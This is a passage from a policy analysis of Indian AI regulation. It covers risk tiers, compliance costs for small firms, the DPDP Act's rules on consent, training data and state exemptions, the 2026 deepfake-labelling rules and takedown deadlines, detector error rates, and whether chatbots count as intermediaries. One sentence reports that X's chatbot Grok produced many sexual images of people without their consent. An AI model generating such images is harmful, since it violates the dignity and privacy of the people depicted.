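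The government answers that existing laws still apply. But those laws offer weak protection against discrimination, because India has no general law against discrimination by private businesses. To prove discrimination, the tailor would also need to learn how the system had treated other applicants.

CeRAI, a research centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, offers a better defence of voluntary rules. It argues that self-regulation can establish industry norms, make rules more predictable for businesses and give policymakers evidence for later laws. But CeRAI would first classify AI uses by risk and apply self-regulation only to suitable ones, which probably excludes systems that decide who gets credit.

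Voluntary rules for industry also do little about the government's own use of AI. Shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Tech Policy Press' *India's Global AI Pitch Masks a Troubling Reality at Home* warned that religious minorities in India faced growing surveillance and discrimination. Sinha complained that the government had singled out only deepfakes and left facial recognition in public services largely alone. Binding rules on deepfakes followed in February 2026. The RBI can supervise a bank's software, but the police have no equivalent regulator. A law that regulated AI by its uses could cover the police if Parliament did not exempt the state.

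### Do risk tiers suit India?

Some critics doubt that India should sort AI by risk. Law and Other Things, an Indian legal blog, published Amrita Vasudevan's critical commentary on the country's adoption of a risk-based framework. Sorting by risk is difficult partly because a government has to decide which uses are dangerous before it has seen much of the harm. India has little evidence for these decisions, so the Guidelines committee proposed a national database of AI incidents. A list copied from Europe could also miss local dangers, such as the bad crop advice that Ray described, because the EU does not treat farming advice as high-risk.

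A common argument for risk-based rules is that India's regulators are too stretched to check everything. *The Indian AI Odyssey* (2026), from NLIU, a law university in Bhopal, argues that regulators should concentrate on areas such as healthcare, banking and law enforcement, where AI systems handle sensitive information and make decisions that directly affect people's lives. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Tiwari (2026) urges the government to study the EU's risk tiers and South Korea's AI law.

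The reply is persuasive because the difficulties are mainly reasons not to copy the EU's list. India could start with a few uses whose dangers are already clear, such as lending, medical diagnosis and policing, and add others as the incident database grows. It would still have to stop companies from escaping the rules by describing risky products as less risky ones.

### The cost to small firms

The main argument against an early law is that small companies would suffer most. An audit fee that is trivial for Google could cost a start-up a month's wages. Shekar and colleagues worried that uniform rules would bring compliance "at a cost" without winning the cooperation of an industry that ranges from big technology companies to very small businesses. They also described the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that regulates a technology early doesn't yet know its effects, but one that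 waits may find the technology too entrenched to control.

Risk tiers would remove much of this burden, since most small companies don't make high-risk products. Among those that do, a company's size doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it could cause. A ten-person start-up that sells its scoring system to twenty lenders could affect more applicants than a large bank does. And under voluntary rules, as Malhotra pointed out, responsible firms may pay to comply while less scrupulous competitors do not.

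The government could lower the cost further by subsidising audits for small developers of high-risk systems. That would resemble the cheap accreditation that Shekar and colleagues suggested, except that the start-up would have to pass the audit before selling its loan scorer.

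## Personal data and deepfakes

AI companies in India must already follow the DPDP Act, which governs personal data, and the IT Rules, which set out what online platforms must do about deepfakes and other content. Sahiba has no known signed statement on either. The Dialogue may well have responded to the official consultations, but no published response of its own is known. The nearest evidence is the 2023 paper by Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues on who should be responsible for AI.

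In December 2021, Amar Patnaik, the politician Sahiba once worked for, dissented from parts of an earlier data protection bill and asked for data regulators in the states, MediaNama reported. His position is not evidence of hers. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 has a single national board.

### Consent and the duties of companies

Under the DPDP Act, an organisation that decides why and how to use someone's digital personal data normally needs that person's consent. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count, and must be able to withdraw it just as easily. Before asking for consent, the organisation must explain what data it wants and why, and it may use only the data that purpose requires.

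The Act also lists "legitimate uses" that need no consent, such as medical emergencies, court orders and state benefits. It has no equivalent of the European rule that lets a company use personal data for its own "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the person's. AI developers in Europe often rely on that rule for training data.

Organisations must keep data secure, report breaches to the people affected and to the Data Protection Board, and erase data once its purpose has ended or the person withdraws consent. The Board can impose a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (roughly 30 million US dollars) for poor security. The government can designate organisations as "significant", usually because they hold sensitive data or a lot of data. These organisations must arrange yearly audits and check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights.

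MeitY published draft Rules under the Act on 3 January 2025 and took comments until 18 February, according to The Leaflet's *All you wanted to know about the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection* (2025). The final Rules followed on 14 November. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) called this the "full operationalisation" of the Act, but the government's timetable delayed most of the duties:

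- **November 2025:** the provisions that set up the Board.
- **November 2026:** registration of consent managers, which are services that let people give, review and withdraw consent in one place.
- **May 2027:** nearly everything else, including notice, consent, security and children's data.

On that timetable, the Board cannot yet penalise a company for ignoring the main duties.

### Training a model on Indian web pages

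The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had to publish by law. A firm in Hyderabad that copies millions of Telugu web pages to train a language model can therefore use a blogger's post about her own illness, and the names in an official register that must be public by law. But if a neighbour described the same illness on a forum, the Act would apply, because the blogger did not publish that information herself. It would also apply to a leaked customer list.

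So the exemption depends on who published the data, which usually cannot be determined by a program that copies web pages. The firm also cannot ask millions of people for consent. It could filter out names and phone numbers before training, but automatic filters miss some and also remove harmless information about public figures.

Its other option is the research exemption, which takes processing outside the Act if it is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person, and the work meets standards set out in the Rules. A university studying Telugu dialects would have a good claim to the exemption and a firm building a commercial chatbot a weaker one, although the Act does not define research or expressly limit it to non-profit work. The exemption would not cover a lender that then used the scraped data to decide on a particular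 tailor's loan.

*Pixelated Perjury*, from the Tech Law Forum at NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, says the Act does not address AI training on personal data scraped without consent. The paper is right that the Act has no rule written for AI training, but the general rules still cover the neighbour's post and the leaked list, so the firm would be unwise to treat everything online as free to use.

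Erasing personal data is harder still, because a trained model may reproduce what a web page said even after the firm deletes the page from its files. The machine unlearning project at IIT Jodhpur is an attempt to solve this problem.

Shekar and colleagues had counted on data protection law to bind AI companies, but its protection for training data has been patchy and late.

### Children and the state

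The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company needs verifiable consent from a parent before it uses a child's data, and it may not track children or target advertisements at them, with some exceptions for bodies such as schools and hospitals. A 17-year-old who wants to use an AI tutor would need a parent's approval, and the company would have to check that the parent was a real adult, which can mean collecting the parent's personal data too. In 2021, another member of Parliament asked for a lower age of consent so that children could benefit from technology, according to MediaNama.

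*Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, listed children's data, notices, data retention and exemptions for state agencies among the "critical gaps" in the draft Rules. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, also sent *comments and feedback to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), which discussed the notices that companies owe to people whose data they held before the Act began.

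The state's exemptions are the most serious of these problems. The central government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. An exempt agency does not need consent and does not have to erase data or report a breach to the people affected. The government can also order a company to hand over information and, on security grounds, forbid it to tell the person concerned.

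Civil society groups and some politicians argue that this conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment. The court held that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. Vivek Tankha, a member of Parliament, made this argument against the 2021 bill. The Act does not require the government to show that an exemption is proportionate or to get a judge's approval. The central government also appoints the Board's members.

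The government's best reply is that the police cannot ask a suspect for consent before investigating. That justifies exempting the police from the consent requirement, but not from keeping the data secure or answering to an independent body. The wider exemption matters for AI because police forces use facial recognition, and an exempt force could build a database of faces under few of the Act's limits.

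### Safe harbour and the path to binding rules

Safe harbour comes from Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000. The intermediaries it covers include social media, telecom networks, web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). To keep this protection, a platform must follow the IT Rules and remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court interpreted "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a government notice, so that platforms would not have to judge the legality of every post someone complained about. A platform that loses safe harbour loses a defence, but a court must still find that it broke some other law before holding it liable.

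Deepfakes became a national issue in November 2023, after a faked video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread online. In *Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake*, Giridhar and Singh warned against "reactionary calls" for special rules on spreading deepfakes and wanted India to regulate AI and platforms together. MeitY responded to the issue on 26 December 2023 with an advisory telling platforms to explain clearly to users what the IT Rules already prohibited, including impersonation and misinformation, and to warn them of the penalties. In its March 2024 advisory, MeitY also asked for labels or metadata on possible deepfakes.

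On 22 October 2025 MeitY published draft rules that would make labels compulsory. It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer has made or altered so that people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event.

The ministry narrowed the draft in some ways. It excluded plain text, routine editing such as colour correction, and good-faith work such as subtitles and training materials. It also dropped a requirement that labels cover at least 10% of an image or play for the first 10% of an audio clip. *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, welcomed these changes.

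In other ways the final rules are stricter. The draft applied to services that help people create synthetic content, but the final version also covers those that only share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). MeitY also added filters for unlawful synthetic content, a way for victims to learn a user's identity, and much shorter deadlines. The public had no chance to comment on these additions.

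### The duties and deadlines

The rules require platforms to use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop users from making or sharing certain synthetic content, including sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, forged documents, and deceptive fakes of real people or events. Platforms may allow other synthetic content if it is labelled.

Other synthetic content needs an easily noticed label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata identifying the service used to make or alter the file. It may not let users remove the label, notice or metadata.

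Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether a post is synthetic before it appears, check the answer with technical tools, and label the post if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled or prohibited synthetic content has failed in its duties and could lose safe harbour.

Nishith Desai Associates compared the old and new deadlines:

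| What the intermediary must do | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a court order or government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a person's complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Act on most other complaints that ask it to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
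| Remind users of the rules and penalties | Every year | Every 3 months |

A later draft would keep the label visible throughout a video, according to Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules*.

### A faked video of a candidate

Two days before a state election, a man uses free software on his laptop to make a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race. No online service is involved, so nothing adds a label or metadata. At 6 p.m. he uploads the video to a large platform and declares that it is not synthetic.

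The platform has to check the video. If its detector recognises the fake, the platform should block it, because deceptive fakes of real people are prohibited even with a label. Suppose the detector misses it and the video goes out without a label. By 8 p.m., thousands of people have shared it.

The candidate now complains of impersonation, and the platform has until 10 p.m. to remove the video. If an authorised government officer sends a notice at 8 p.m. instead, the platform has until 11 p.m. Under the old deadline for government notices, the video could have stayed up until the morning of the vote.

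The platform must then act against the man, for example by suspending his account, and preserve the evidence. It must also disclose his identity to the candidate if the law requires it. If it removed the video because of an official notice, it must use automated tools to block exact copies. This duty does not cover content removed only after a user's complaint. Someone can also evade the block by cropping the video or filming it off a screen.

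### Labels and detection

The man lied on the form, as most people who make malicious deepfakes will. *AI Content regulation in India*, a Hindustan Times opinion article, describes fraudsters who faked images of India's finance minister and who are very unlikely to have ticked the box. Labels therefore appear mainly on content from honest users. They still help when someone shares an openly synthetic advertisement, or when a tool adds metadata that a later user doesn't remove. But viewers who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more, and they may stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. A law professor at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences called this second problem "label fatigue" in The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026).

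This objection is not decisive, because India also relies on blocking and removal for the worst content. Blocking depends on detection, however, and WITNESS found that detectors give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, and often mistake real content for fake and fake content for real.

Even a fairly good detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose users upload ten million items a day, of which 1% are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of genuine items. Each day it would catch 90,000 synthetic items, miss 10,000, and flag 198,000 genuine ones, more than two-thirds of everything it flagged. A wrong label on a real video of police violence could lead people to dismiss it, and the rules give the person who filmed it no specific right of appeal.

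The rules require a large platform to take only reasonable and proportionate steps to check declarations. But Nishith Desai Associates noted that the rules leave unclear what counts as "knowledge", and whether a platform could lose its safe harbour for innocently failing to detect a fake. This uncertainty would lead a cautious platform to label too much content.

WITNESS wanted model developers to embed signals of origin when content is created, using open standards that every platform can read. The Week's contributor likewise wanted everyone from developer to user to share responsibility. Both ideas resemble the division of duties in the 2023 paper by Shekar, Sahiba and their colleagues, but that doesn't mean any of the four oppose the 2026 rules. Shared duties wouldn't entirely suit CoRE-AI's largest members, because Google and Microsoft build models as well as run platforms and would gain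 some duties as developers.

Signals added to content when it is created would make output from the popular commercial tools easier to identify, and platforms could then concentrate their checks on the rest. They would not have caught the man with the laptop, who could use software that adds no signals.

### Short deadlines and over-removal

Three hours gives a platform little time to ask a lawyer whether a notice is valid or a video is satire. A platform can lose its safe harbour by leaving a post up, but removing a lawful post usually does it little harm, so it has a strong incentive to remove too much.

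Sinha (2026) reported in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to automated blocking of identical copies, which became compulsory in February, and not to more government orders. Official figures fit that explanation, since agencies sent platforms only about 298,000 links between March and July. The rise is therefore evidence about the rule on identical copies and has little bearing on the three-hour deadline.

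It does not show how many of the removals were wrong either. Individual cases are better evidence of that. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party went to the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026, complaining that Meta had blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations that carried the name or photograph of its leader Rahul Gandhi. Instagram also restricted the account of the cartoonist Satish Acharya and took down reels that the legal news site LiveLaw had posted about Supreme Court hearings. LiveLaw has brought its own challenge. One possible cause is that a system blocked harmless posts because they contained the same photograph as a banned one. The court has yet to test the allegations in the Congress petition, which Meta opposes, and has adjourned the case until 18 January.

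Fast removal is still worth the risk for some content. Every additional view of a sexual deepfake harms the victim, and WITNESS accepted short deadlines for such images and for child abuse material. It objected to applying the same three-hour deadline to an official notice about defamation. India could keep the two-hour limit for intimate images, allow more time for disputed political speech outside election periods, and require platforms to tell users why they removed a post and how to appeal. A quick appeal would also help the candidate's opponents if she used a complaint to remove a genuine video.

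### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

Safe harbour protects services that carry other people's content, but a chatbot generates its own. This distinction became urgent on 2 January 2026, when MeitY sent X a notice after its chatbot Grok produced a large number of sexual images of people without their consent. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images* raised the question of whether a company that provides such a system can claim a protection designed for neutral platforms.

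Later in 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied that it depends on the service and its functions, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI Safe Harbour Status Dependent on Function* (2026). The answer is legally defensible, since one product may both host users' files and generate new ones, but it gives companies little guidance.

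On 20 May, the Calcutta High Court had taken a more definite, though provisional, view that ChatGPT is an "originator" because it generates content rather than merely passing it on. The online marketplace IndiaMart had brought the case because ChatGPT did not show the company's links. The court left the final decision for trial and called for legislation to divide liability between developers and users, as JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) explained.

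If other courts agree, AI companies will not be able to claim safe harbour for what their chatbots produce. But the February rules apply to intermediaries, so these companies could argue they do not have to label their output or embed metadata in it. X would still have duties as the platform where people posted Grok's images. A company that offered only an image generator might have none under these rules.
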